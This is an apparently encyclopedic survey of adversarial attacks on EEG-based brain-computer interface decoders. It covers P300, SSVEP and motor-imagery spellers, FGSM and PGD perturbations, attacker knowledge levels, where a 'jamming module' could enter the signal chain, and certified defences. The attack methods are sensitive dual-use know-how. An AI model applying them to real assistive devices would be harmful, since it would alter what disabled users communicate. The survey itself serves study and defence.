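# Adversarial examples in brain-computer interfaces and other neural decoders

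## Neural decoders and adversarial examples

A neural decoder is a trained program that maps recorded brain activity to an output such as a letter, a movement command or a diagnosis. It is the core of a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity, decodes it, acts on the result and usually shows it to the user. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, who may lose every other means of communication, can spell words with a BCI. Other BCIs steer wheelchairs or help clinicians assess patients with disorders of consciousness.

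An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately computed change that makes a model give a wrong output. Adversarial examples are best known from image classifiers, but they also affect neural decoders. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, reported what they believed to be the first attack on neural networks that classify scalp recordings. Decoders differ from image classifiers in two ways that matter for such attacks. Anyone can label a picture by looking at it, but hardly anyone could tell from a brain recording which letter a person intended. The person who produces the input also normally sees the output and reacts to it, so later input depends on earlier output, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop.

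### From the scalp to the screen

Most of the experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity as voltages on the scalp. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in their survey of hardware and methods, *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, attribute its popularity to portability, low risk to the user and millisecond time resolution. But the signal is poor, because a limited number of electrodes gives little spatial detail, and noise from the surroundings or the user's tiredness contaminates the recording.

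*EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2016) divides a BCI into five stages: data collection, signal processing, feature extraction, classification and feedback. A neural network combines feature extraction and classification into one stage. The P300 speller, which Farwell and Donchin invented in 1988, is a convenient example for following a signal through these stages, and *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes one in detail.

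The screen shows 36 characters in six rows and six columns. The user looks at one of them, say Y, while the computer lights up the rows and columns one at a time in random order, each for 100 milliseconds followed by a 75-millisecond blank. Only two of the twelve flashes include the Y, and the brain responds differently to these rare events. A cap with 64 electrodes records the voltage 240 times a second. Software keeps the frequencies between 0.1 and 40 Hz, rescales each channel to zero mean and unit variance, and cuts out the 600 milliseconds after the start of each flash, a segment called a trial. The decoder receives each trial as a table of numbers with 64 rows and 144 columns and outputs the probability that it contains the response to a rare event.

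One flash is seldom enough, because background activity swamps a single response. The speller therefore runs through all twelve flashes up to fifteen times, for a maximum of 180 trials and 31.5 seconds per character. A vote over the repeats picks the row and column with the strongest evidence. The program types the character where they cross, and the user sees whether it is right. For one of the two people in the data set, the speller got 64% of characters right with five repeats and 91% with fifteen, while the information rate fell from 13.1 to 8.0 bits a minute. An attacker who wants a different letter only has to make that letter's row and column score highest, which does not require changing the output on all 180 trials.

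### The signals

The P300 is a positive voltage deflection that appears roughly 250 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event that the person is watching for. It is strongest over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and grows as the event becomes rarer. Lawhern and colleagues count it among the strongest signatures EEG can detect.

When someone looks at a flickering target, the EEG over the visual cortex oscillates at the frequency of the flicker and at its multiples. This response is called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). In the SSVEP speller that Zhang and colleagues examined, 40 characters flicker at once, at frequencies from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. The decoder builds sine and cosine waves for each candidate frequency, finds the weighted sum of channels that correlates best with them (a method called canonical correlation analysis), and outputs the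 character with the highest correlation. Because the characters don't have to flash in turn, this speller is far faster than the P300 speller. The best eight of 35 people reached about 155 to 189 bits a minute.

Motor imagery needs no stimulus. When a person imagines moving one hand, rhythms at about 8–12 and 18–26 Hz weaken over the motor areas on the opposite side of the brain. These changes are small and vary a great deal, both between people and from day to day in the same person. Users usually need training, and calibration takes about 20 minutes.

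When a person notices an error, including one made by a machine, their brain produces an error-related potential. After wrong feedback from a BCI, this appears as a negative deflection at about 350 milliseconds, followed by a positive one at about 500. A second decoder can detect this pattern and delete the letter that the first decoder has just typed. The signal is relevant to security because the same recording then contains evidence that the user disagreed with the output.

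Researchers usually test attacks on the same small set of public recordings rather than collecting new data.

| Public data set | Signal | People | Channels | What the decoder has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI Competition IV, set 2a | Motor imagery | 9 | 22 | Left hand, right hand, feet, tongue |
| BCI Competition III, set II | P300 | 2 | 64 | Flashes with and without the chosen character |
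| Six-image P300 set | P300 | 8, four of them disabled | 32 | Chosen image against the other five |
| Kaggle BCI Challenge | Error-related potential | 26 | 56 | Right and wrong feedback from a P300 speller |
| SSVEP benchmark | SSVEP | 35 | 64 | 40 flicker frequencies |

The datasets are small by the standards of image classification, with few people and little data from each, such as 340 trials per person in the Kaggle set. The two P300 sets and the Kaggle set are also badly unbalanced, since most flashes don't include the chosen character or image and most feedback is correct. A decoder that always gave the more common answer would therefore have fairly high plain accuracy, so Zhang and Wu also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

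### The decoders

Three kinds of decoder recur in this research. The first is the convolutional neural network, especially EEGNet, which Lawhern and colleagues designed to work across several kinds of signal with little training data. Its first layer slides four or eight short filters along the time axis, and training tunes them to select frequency bands. For each band, two more filters form weighted sums across the electrodes to pick out activity from particular places on the scalp. A later layer condenses about half a second of each resulting signal and mixes the summaries, and the last layer turns them into class probabilities. The network has between 796 and 2,322 adjustable parameters, depending on the task and the number of filters. DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet, the larger networks usually used alongside it, have between about 40,000 and 176,000. The choice of models has changed little.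 *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) still compared a new design with EEGNet and DeepConvNet under attack.

An older approach to motor imagery joins spatial filters to a linear classifier. It starts from the fact that a rhythm which weakens also loses variance. The method of common spatial patterns (CSP) looks for a set of electrode weights w that makes the variance of the weighted signal large for one class and small for the other. As *BCI-Based Rehabilitation on the Stroke in Sequela Stage* sets it out, with Σ₁ and Σ₂ the average covariance matrices of the two classes, w maximises

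J(w) = (wᵀΣ₁w) / (wᵀΣ₂w),

and the solutions come from the generalised eigenvalue problem Σ₁w = λΣ₂w. A large λ marks a filter that favours the first class, a small one a filter that favours the second. The decoder keeps a few from each end, takes the logarithm of each filtered signal's relative variance, a step that *EEG Signal Prediction for Motor Imagery Classification in Brain–Computer Interfaces* writes out, and passes these few numbers to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adds them up with weights and compares the sum with a threshold. CSP+LDA is no museum piece. In *Long-Term BCI Training of a Tetraplegic User*, a user who was paralysed in all four limbs worked with it live, with three filters from each end.

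The Riemannian pipeline also describes a trial by its covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together, but treats the whole matrix as one point in a curved space. Covariance matrices are symmetric and positive definite, and such matrices do not fill ordinary flat space. *The largest EEG-based BCI reproducibility study for open science* (2024) explains that Riemannian methods therefore measure distance along the shortest path that stays among matrices of this kind. For two matrices A and B, one such distance is

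d(A, B) = ‖log(A^(−1/2) B A^(−1/2))‖.

The simplest decoder that uses it computes a mean matrix for each class and assigns a new trial to the class with the nearest mean, as *A New Generation of Brain-Computer Interface Based on Riemannian Geometry* (2013) proposes. The alternative is to project every matrix onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the curved one at the overall mean, and run an ordinary linear classifier there. The P300 speller described above uses this second method, after first applying sixteen spatial filters that bring out the P300 (a method named xDAWN). A covariance matrix alone discards the time course on which the P300 depends, so the speller stacks the average response for each class on top of the filtered trial before computing the matrix. Part of the enlarged matrix then records how closely the trial resembles each average, as the formulas in the supplement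 to *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) show. Finally, the speller computes the probability with logistic regression in the tangent space.

A Riemannian decoder won the Kaggle challenge in 2015, and neural networks have not made such decoders obsolete. In the comparison by Lawhern and colleagues, the networks did better on P300 data, but the Riemannian pipeline beat all of them on error-related potentials from people who were not in the training data. An account of attacks that covered only neural networks would miss many of the decoders that BCIs use.

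### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

Write x for a trial, f for the decoder and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The altered trial x′ is an adversarial example if

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The number ε is the perturbation budget, which limits the size of δ as measured by a chosen norm. Under the maximum norm, no single sample on any channel may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean or L2 norm, ε limits the total change over all samples, so a large change in one place is allowed if the changes elsewhere are small. In some studies, including Zhang and Wu's, f(x′) must differ from the true label instead of from the decoder's earlier output. The two definitions hardly differ for a nearly perfect image classifier, but they do for a decoder that gets a third of its clean trials wrong, because accuracy under attack then includes errors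 that the attacker did not cause.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image network output a chosen wrong label, and found one that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely legible still left a network with 51% accuracy, while computed changes with about a sixteenth of that amplitude reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled networks other than the one used to compute them, which is called transfer. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to dating the field from this work, because researchers had shown in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email could defeat a linear spam filter.

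The search of 2013 was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and computes how the loss changes with each entry of the input. It then moves every entry by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss:

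x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the true label. An attacker seldom knows which letter the user has in mind, and can put the decoder's own output in the place of y. For a targeted attack, one that forces a chosen output, the attacker uses the loss for that output and steps in the direction that lowers it. An untargeted attack only forces an error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

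xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π brings the result back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the usual test of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from experiments on images and doesn't prove the conjecture for EEG. FGSM is a weaker test in practice, and a decoder that withstands it may still fail under PGD. Designers can also use the same gradients for adversarial training, in which they train the model on adversarial examples recomputed as training proceeds.

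Both methods need a gradient, which any deep-learning library can compute for EEGNet. The Riemannian pipeline is also differentiable, despite its matrix logarithms and separate stages. Zhang and colleagues rewrote it in TensorFlow, a deep-learning library, to obtain gradients through the whole pipeline.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters. The model may be leaked or public, or the attacker may be its designer, testing the worst case. In a gray-box attack, as Zhang and Wu use the term, the attacker has the training data but not the model, and trains a substitute to compute perturbations. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the decoder's responses, as a buyer of a commercial headset could, and uses them to train the substitute. Gray-box and black-box attacks both rely on perturbations transferring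 from the substitute to the target decoder. Usage of these labels varies. The typical gray-box attacker in *Wild Patterns* knows the features and the type of model but lacks the training data, nearly the reverse of Zhang and Wu's. Biggio and Roli also distinguish evasion, which alters inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, which alters the training data. FGSM and PGD, as described here, are evasion methods.

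### How small is small

Studies of decoders give the size of a perturbation either as ε or as a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR), the power of the signal divided by the power of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SPR means a smaller perturbation. The conversion is easy when the signal has zero mean and unit variance, since its power is then 1. FGSM changes every sample by exactly ε in one direction or the other, which gives a power of ε² and

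SPR = 10 · log₁₀(1/ε²) = −20 · log₁₀ ε.

A budget of ε = 0.1 therefore corresponds to 20 dB, and ε = 0.05 to 26 dB. At 25 dB, the perturbation's root-mean-square amplitude is about 5.6% of the signal's.

Values of ε from different studies cannot be compared without knowing their norms. Zhang and colleagues attacked the P300 speller with ε = 0.5, where ε is the L2 norm of the perturbation on one channel over 350 milliseconds, or 84 samples. This averages only 0.5/√84 ≈ 0.055 per sample, which gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 25 dB for a signal of unit variance. They measured 25 dB for one of their two subjects and 21 dB for the other, so this estimate can be off by several decibels on real recordings. The ratio also depends on the period over which power is averaged. When they used the whole recording for a character instead of only the perturbed periods, the ratios rose to about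 30 and 26 dB, because the perturbation was present for only about a third of the time.

None of these figures gives the size of the perturbation in microvolts. For the six-image P300 set, Zhang and Wu subtracted the mean, divided by ten and cut off everything beyond ±5. If the raw values were in microvolts, the usual unit for EEG, a budget of 0.1 on the scaled data is a change of 1 µV, against a range of ±50 µV that the decoder receives. In the best-known image example, Goodfellow and colleagues' budget of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can encode. The nearest equivalent in EEG would be amplifier noise, which differs between devices, and a budget in normalised units doesn't show whether a perturbation is larger or smaller than that noise.

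### Where the perturbation enters

All of this assumes that the attacker can add δ to x, the recording that the decoder receives after amplification, filtering and rescaling. Zhang and Wu explicitly assume an attacker who inserts a "jamming module" between preprocessing and the decoder. They consider this feasible because many BCIs send preprocessed EEG to a computer, a phone or the cloud. Many of the 21 commercial headsets that Gu and colleagues list transmit wirelessly, over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, treat every stage of the chain, and every link between stages, as a possible point of attack.

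Most published attacks make the generous assumption that the attacker can set every sample on every channel to the desired value, with no electrode distorting the perturbation and no filter removing part of it. Whether anyone can get this access in a working device is an engineering question, separate from the mathematics. Timing is another difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues raise against earlier work. A perturbation computed from a complete trial is ready only when the trial is over, and by then the data may already have gone to the decoder.

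The evidence on neural decoders comes from mathematical analysis, offline experiments on stored recordings, tests on physical signals and devices, comparisons of defences, and studies with a live user. Offline experiments can measure how often a perturbation changes the output, but hardware tests are needed to show that an attacker could deliver it, and studies with a live user are needed to show what a person does when the wrong letter appears.

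## Why small perturbations change a decoder's output, and what can be proved

Mathematical analysis can help explain why a perturbation of a few percent changes a decoder's output when ordinary noise of the same size usually doesn't. In some cases it can also prove that no perturbation of a given size will change the output. A linear decoder is enough to show most of these effects.

### Small changes that add up

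Write a trial as one long list x of n numbers, one for every sample on every channel. Let the decoder choose between two classes by the sign of a score

s(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight for each number. Linear discriminant analysis has this form when it works directly on the samples. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. If the attacker may change each sample by at most ε, the best choice is to push every sample by the full ε in the direction that its weight favours. No product then cancels another, and the score shifts by

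ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If the signs are random instead, most of the products cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂.

The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ measures the attacker's advantage over random noise. It is 1 if only one sample has a nonzero weight and √n if all n weights have the same size. A motor-imagery trial with 22 channels and 1,000 samples per channel (four seconds at 250 samples a second) has n = 22,000, so the ratio can reach √22,000 ≈ 148. If the weights followed a bell curve centered on zero, it would be about 118.

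Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for images. They tested it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, a linear model for which FGSM finds the exact worst case. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Over a short distance, a neural network is approximately linear, with the gradient of its score in place of w. They argued that designers deliberately keep networks close to linear to make them easier to train, and that the same easily computed perturbations therefore work on them.

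If this is right, random noise should do almost no harm to an EEG decoder, even at an amplitude where a computed perturbation is harmful. Zhang and Wu checked this by adding +ε or −ε at random to every sample. On the six-image P300 set, with EEGNet trained and tested on the same person, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 81.6%. An attack with the same ε reduced it to 19.5%. None of the networks they tested lost more than about three percentage points on average from the random noise.

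The argument also implies that replacing a neural network with a simpler decoder won't solve the problem. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), an audit of EEG decoders, reports that CSP+LDA lost even more accuracy than EEGNet under the same PGD attack. Only the last step of CSP+LDA is linear, but an attacker can still use its gradient in the same way.

The figure of 148 compares the attacker with noise that is independent across samples and channels. Real background activity varies in far fewer than 22,000 independent directions, because preprocessing removes everything outside a band such as 4–40 Hz and neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same activity. A decoder trained on such data tends to put its weights in those directions, where the background is strong. If the background has k independent directions of equal strength, the attacker's advantage over it is at most about √k instead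 of √n.

A band 36 Hz wide holds about 2 × 36 × 4 = 288 independent values in four seconds. For 22 unrelated channels, this would give k ≈ 6,300 and an advantage of about 80. If the 22 channels carried only eight independent signals, k would be about 2,300 and the advantage about 48. So filtering and correlation might cut the advantage to a half or a third, but the attacker would still do far better than chance. By the same reasoning, noise that resembles EEG should do more harm than broadband noise of equal power. Bindra's results are mixed. At a strength of 0.25, noise in the high-beta band hurt EEGNet more than broadband noise did, but noise in the alpha band hurt it slightly less.

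Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. Their result depends on the decision boundary, the surface where the output switches from one class to another. They proved that if this surface curves only slightly, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that can change the output in order to change it too, where d is the number of input dimensions and size is measured by the L2 norm.

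They also considered an attacker who can only move within m randomly chosen dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, so one limited to one percent of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as large. The result is relevant to BCIs because electrodes and filters may prevent an attacker from setting every sample freely. But it assumes that the available directions are random with respect to the decoder, which is not true of the directions a filter lets through. The decoder learned from data that had passed through the same filter, so it probably responds strongly to these directions, and the required perturbation should grow by less than the theorem suggests.

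An attack has to move a trial across the decision boundary, so a large advantage over noise doesn't by itself make a decoder easy to attack. For a linear decoder, the distance to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes the emphasis on high dimension because this distance also matters. In its example, the images depend on only two numbers and infinitely many lines separate the two classes, but adversarial examples exist for the lines that pass close to the data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition, that small perturbations can suffice when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖.

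The two positions are compatible because high dimension explains why a computed perturbation is more effective than random noise, and distance from the decision boundary determines whether a small perturbation is enough to change the output. Many EEG trials probably lie near the boundary. When Bindra trained EEGNet on one session and tested it on another, it classified only 59% of four-class motor-imagery trials correctly, even without an attack.

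### Features that predict well and break easily

The linear argument shows how a perturbation works but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

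E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation the attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Some features meet the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these fragile features along with the robust ones. An attacker can then reverse the fragile features without making a change that a person would notice.

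"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment in which the researchers perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help predict the classes in ordinary images.

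They also rebuilt the training set so that each image kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was fairly accurate even under attack. When they rebuilt the set from a standard network's features instead, ordinary training produced a network that was accurate on unperturbed images but had almost no robustness.

The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks that learn from similar data will probably find similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who had constructed some that exploit no such features.

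In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubt that the fragile patterns carry much real information. They built robust and fragile versions of two image sets by the same procedure and trained networks on them in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy with a network trained on the original images.

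On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the share for robust features was 79% in the worst of the four cases, and for fragile features it was 31%. On the more varied Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 67% and 13%. The researchers conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. When they used a stronger attack, they also found little robustness in networks trained on the supposedly robust images, which weakens the claim that cleaning the data is enough.

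This dispute matters little in practice for decoders that learn from labelled trials, like those in the experiments above, because a shortcut that works only with labels is still enough to make them vulnerable. The objection would matter more for a decoder that first learns from unlabelled recordings.

Neither group tested its account on EEG. A direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment by perturbing each trial until EEGNet outputs another class, relabelling it as that class, training a new decoder on the result and testing it on clean trials. Zhang and Wu left the cause of their adversarial examples open, but the shape of their perturbations gives some indirect evidence. On the P300 set, the perturbations computed from EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds, roughly where a slow response such as the P300 would appear. Those from DeepConvNet were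 a little more scattered, and those from ShallowConvNet covered all times and frequencies almost evenly. EEGNet's and DeepConvNet's perturbations also worked better on each other's network than on ShallowConvNet. The three networks' perturbations should have been more similar if fragile features in the data were the whole explanation, so the design of the network seems to matter too.

A network that classifies photographs can learn to rely on robust features, which are broadly the ones that people see. This is more complicated with EEG, because the brain response in a single trial is small compared with the background. A P300 decoder that ignored every feature a small perturbation could reverse might therefore have to ignore the P300, the response it is meant to detect.

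Two studies examine whether human brains respond mainly to robust image features. In one of them, *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained image networks both to recognise objects and to predict the EEG of people who had looked at the same pictures. They compared 720 trained networks, from 24 designs, ten people's recordings and three random starting points. The networks that predicted the EEG better also gained more accuracy under attack, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The gains were small. Shuffled or random EEG also produced some improvement, though less than real EEG, so part of the benefit did not depend on how the brain responded to each picture.

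In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) applied a linear decoder to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and the decoder uses it to predict how CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, represents the image a person is looking at. They replaced CLIP with adversarially trained versions but kept the decoder and its training the same. With the best version, the decoder's first guess was the right image 13% more often in relative terms. They also compared, without using the decoder, how the brain and the network group images. Average similarity over four people rose from 0.285 for standard CLIP to 0.425 for the best adversarially trained version.

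Both results fit the idea that the human visual system makes little use of fragile image features. But Guo and colleagues attacked pictures, and Bok and colleagues changed what the decoder had to predict. A decoder could predict robust image features and still depend on fragile patterns in the brain recording.

### What "imperceptible" means for a brain recording

Researchers limit the perturbation of an image so that a person can see that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Because it does, the network's new answer is wrong.

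Nobody can determine the right label for a BCI signal by looking at the trace, because the right label is whatever the user intended. Changing the trace can't change that label. An attacker could replace an entire trial with a genuine recording of someone imagining a left-hand movement. If the user intended something else, the decoder would classify the signal correctly and still get the user's intention wrong. A small perturbation budget therefore serves to make the attack hard to notice, and perhaps easier to deliver. It isn't needed to preserve the label, as it is for images. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception, because clinicians do label some EEG recordings by looking at them.

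Whether a perturbation is hard to notice depends on the person or program inspecting the signal. Zhang and Wu called theirs barely visible based on a plot of ten channels over two seconds, but a clinician using a different display scale might disagree. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians pairs of clean and altered traces and asking them which is which. If they do no better than guessing, the perturbation is imperceptible to them, at least under those viewing conditions.

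Imperceptibility can also be defined relative to an artifact detector, which is software that rejects trials spoiled by blinks, muscle activity or loose electrodes. The simplest detectors reject trials with unusually large voltages, and a perturbation a tenth the size of the signal will rarely trigger such a rule. One could call a perturbation imperceptible to the detector if it doesn't raise the rejection rate, but this is a weak standard when the detector was designed only to catch blinks.

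A statistical test can be much stricter. It checks whether altered trials follow the same distribution as clean ones, with a stated false-alarm rate and number of trials. A plain FGSM perturbation might well fail this test because it jumps abruptly between +ε and −ε. These jumps put some of its power above 40 Hz, where a recording filtered at 40 Hz has very little. An attacker could smooth the perturbation to hide this, but smoothing would probably weaken it. The P300 speller also collects many trials for each character, so a difference too faint to detect in one trial may be clear in their average.

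The signal-to-perturbation ratio does not determine how a perturbation affects a particular observer, so the observer still has to be named. In Zhang and Wu's tests, the random noise and the attacks had almost the same ratio, about 20 dB on the P300 set and 25.5 dB on motor imagery, but very different effects on the decoder. A perturbation with a high ratio can also stand out, for instance if all its power is at a frequency where the clean recording has none.

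### Lipschitz bounds and margins

Testing a decoder with attacks can prove that it is vulnerable but not that it is safe, since a better attack may exist. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change a stated property of the output, so its usefulness depends heavily on which property is chosen.

Let m(x) be the list of scores that a decoder gives to the classes. The decoder has Lipschitz constant L if its scores never move more than L times as far as its input:

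‖m(x₁) − m(x₂)‖₂ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖₂.

Any perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε then moves the scores by at most Lε. This bounds the movement of the output but doesn't yet say whether the chosen class stays the same. For that we need the margin γ, the score of the chosen class c minus the highest other score. For another class k to overtake c, the perturbation must reduce the difference m_c − m_k by at least γ. This difference is the product of the scores with a vector that has +1 in place c, −1 in place k and 0 elsewhere. The vector has length √2, so the difference can change by at most √2 · Lε. The class therefore cannot change if

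γ > √2 · L · ε.

The condition guarantees only that the output stays constant. If the output for the clean trial is wrong, the decoder will give the same wrong output for every perturbation the certificate covers.

The formulas above give exact robustness conditions for a two-class linear decoder. A perturbation that changes each sample by at most ε cannot change the class if |w·x + b| > ε‖w‖₁, and one with an L2 norm of at most ε cannot change it if |w·x + b| > ε‖w‖₂. CSP+LDA is harder to certify because it uses variances and logarithms. But a perturbation δ can change the L2 norm of a spatially filtered signal by at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, where w is now the spatial filter, and one could build a certificate from this bound.

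For deep networks, computing the smallest valid L is usually impractical. A common alternative is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results, which gives a valid bound that can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer shrinks the first to a tenth and doubles the second. Each layer can double its input, so the product is 4. But together the layers shrink every input to a fifth of its size, so the bound is twenty times too large. Adding layers usually makes the overestimate worse.

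Bindra's audit, a single-author preprint of July 2026, tested EEGNet on BCI Competition IV set 2a, with the Lipschitz constant L computed as a product over layers. For every person and every perturbation budget ε, the decoder's scores moved by no more than Lε, as the bound predicts. However, the margin condition certified no trials as safe at any nonzero budget, from 0.05 to 1.0. At a budget of 0.05, PGD lowered EEGNet's accuracy by only about six points, so most of the trials that the decoder got right withstood the attack, but the bound was too loose to certify any of them.

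Bindra presents this as a certificate that passes while accuracy collapses. That description fits the output-movement check, but if L is a valid bound, the inequality holds for every perturbation, so a violation would only have revealed an error in the calculation. Only the margin condition bears on safety, and it gave no false assurance because it certified nothing. The audit is better evidence that this bound is uninformative than that certificates in general are misleading. Bindra accepts that the bound is conservative and proposes computing tighter ones near the data, which nobody has yet tried on these decoders.

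The preprint also omits the norm used for the PGD budget. If the budget limited each sample separately, a value of 0.25 would allow an L2 change of up to 0.25 × √22,000 ≈ 37 on a trial with 22,000 samples, and a certificate for an L2 budget of 0.25 would cover only a tiny part of the perturbations available to the attacker. Bindra attacked CSP+LDA but did not try to certify it, so the audit doesn't show whether simpler decoders are easier to certify.

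### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the decoder. It replaces the decoder f with a vote over noisy copies of the trial. The smoothed decoder g outputs the class that f gives most often for x + η, where η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method, under the L2 norm. If f outputs the top class with probability p > ½ under the noise, then g cannot change its output for any perturbation with

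‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof is based on the worst case, the least stable decoder consistent with p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best possible statistical test, this shift lowers the probability of the top class most when the boundary of f is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. The probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). This is a lower bound for any decoder with the same p, so it applies to the Riemannian pipeline as well as to EEGNet. In practice one estimates p by running f on many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

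For EEG, the radius R is small compared with the perturbations that attacks use. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84 and R is about 0.21. A sign perturbation with ε = 0.1 on all 22,000 samples has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √22,000 ≈ 14.8, about 70 times the radius. Spread evenly over the trial, an L2 norm of 0.21 is only 0.0014 per sample. For a signal of unit variance, that is a signal-to-perturbation ratio of about 57 dB, while Zhang and Wu's attacks had ratios of 20 to 26 dB.

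Increasing σ makes the radius larger, provided that f still classifies the noisy trial correctly. If f gave the same class for all of 100,000 noisy copies, this would support p ≈ 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and so R ≈ 3.8σ. Covering the perturbation with ε = 0.1 would then require σ ≈ 3.9, which is noise with nearly four times the amplitude of the EEG. A decoder could filter out part of this noise, but it would still have to give the same class for every copy. This seems unlikely for motor imagery, where decoders often misclassify clean trials.

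Even Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 is a lot for a decoder trained only on clean data. In Bindra's stress tests, it lowered EEGNet's accuracy by about 16 points. The usual remedy is to train f on trials with the same noise added, so that p stays high. Neural decoders have been trained with noise before. Bok and colleagues added Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.1, to their fMRI data as a routine measure, though not to obtain a certificate.

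Training with noise does little to protect a network without the vote, at least on images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two kinds of random noise, and FGSM still produced error rates of 86% and 90% on handwritten digits, against 89% for a network trained without noise. FGSM-based adversarial training reduced the error rate to 18%, but it provides no proof of robustness.

*Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to gas spectra, which, like EEG, are measured signals rather than images. It reports the same trade-off, in which more noise increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. For EEG, Bindra's audit may be the only published attempt at a certificate, and it doesn't use smoothing. Trying smoothing on EEG would take little compute, since EEGNet is small enough to classify thousands of noisy copies quickly.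 A useful test would be to train EEGNet at several values of σ and report, for each, its clean accuracy and the share of trials that are both classified correctly and certified at a stated radius.

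## Experiments that perturb one recorded trial at a time

The simplest way to test a decoder is to take a stored trial, compute a perturbation for that trial alone, add it, and run the decoder on the result. The attacker sees the whole trial before changing it and can usually inspect the decoder too. These are ideal conditions for an attack, so the results show how badly a decoder can fail, not how often it would fail in use.

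### The first attacks on EEG networks

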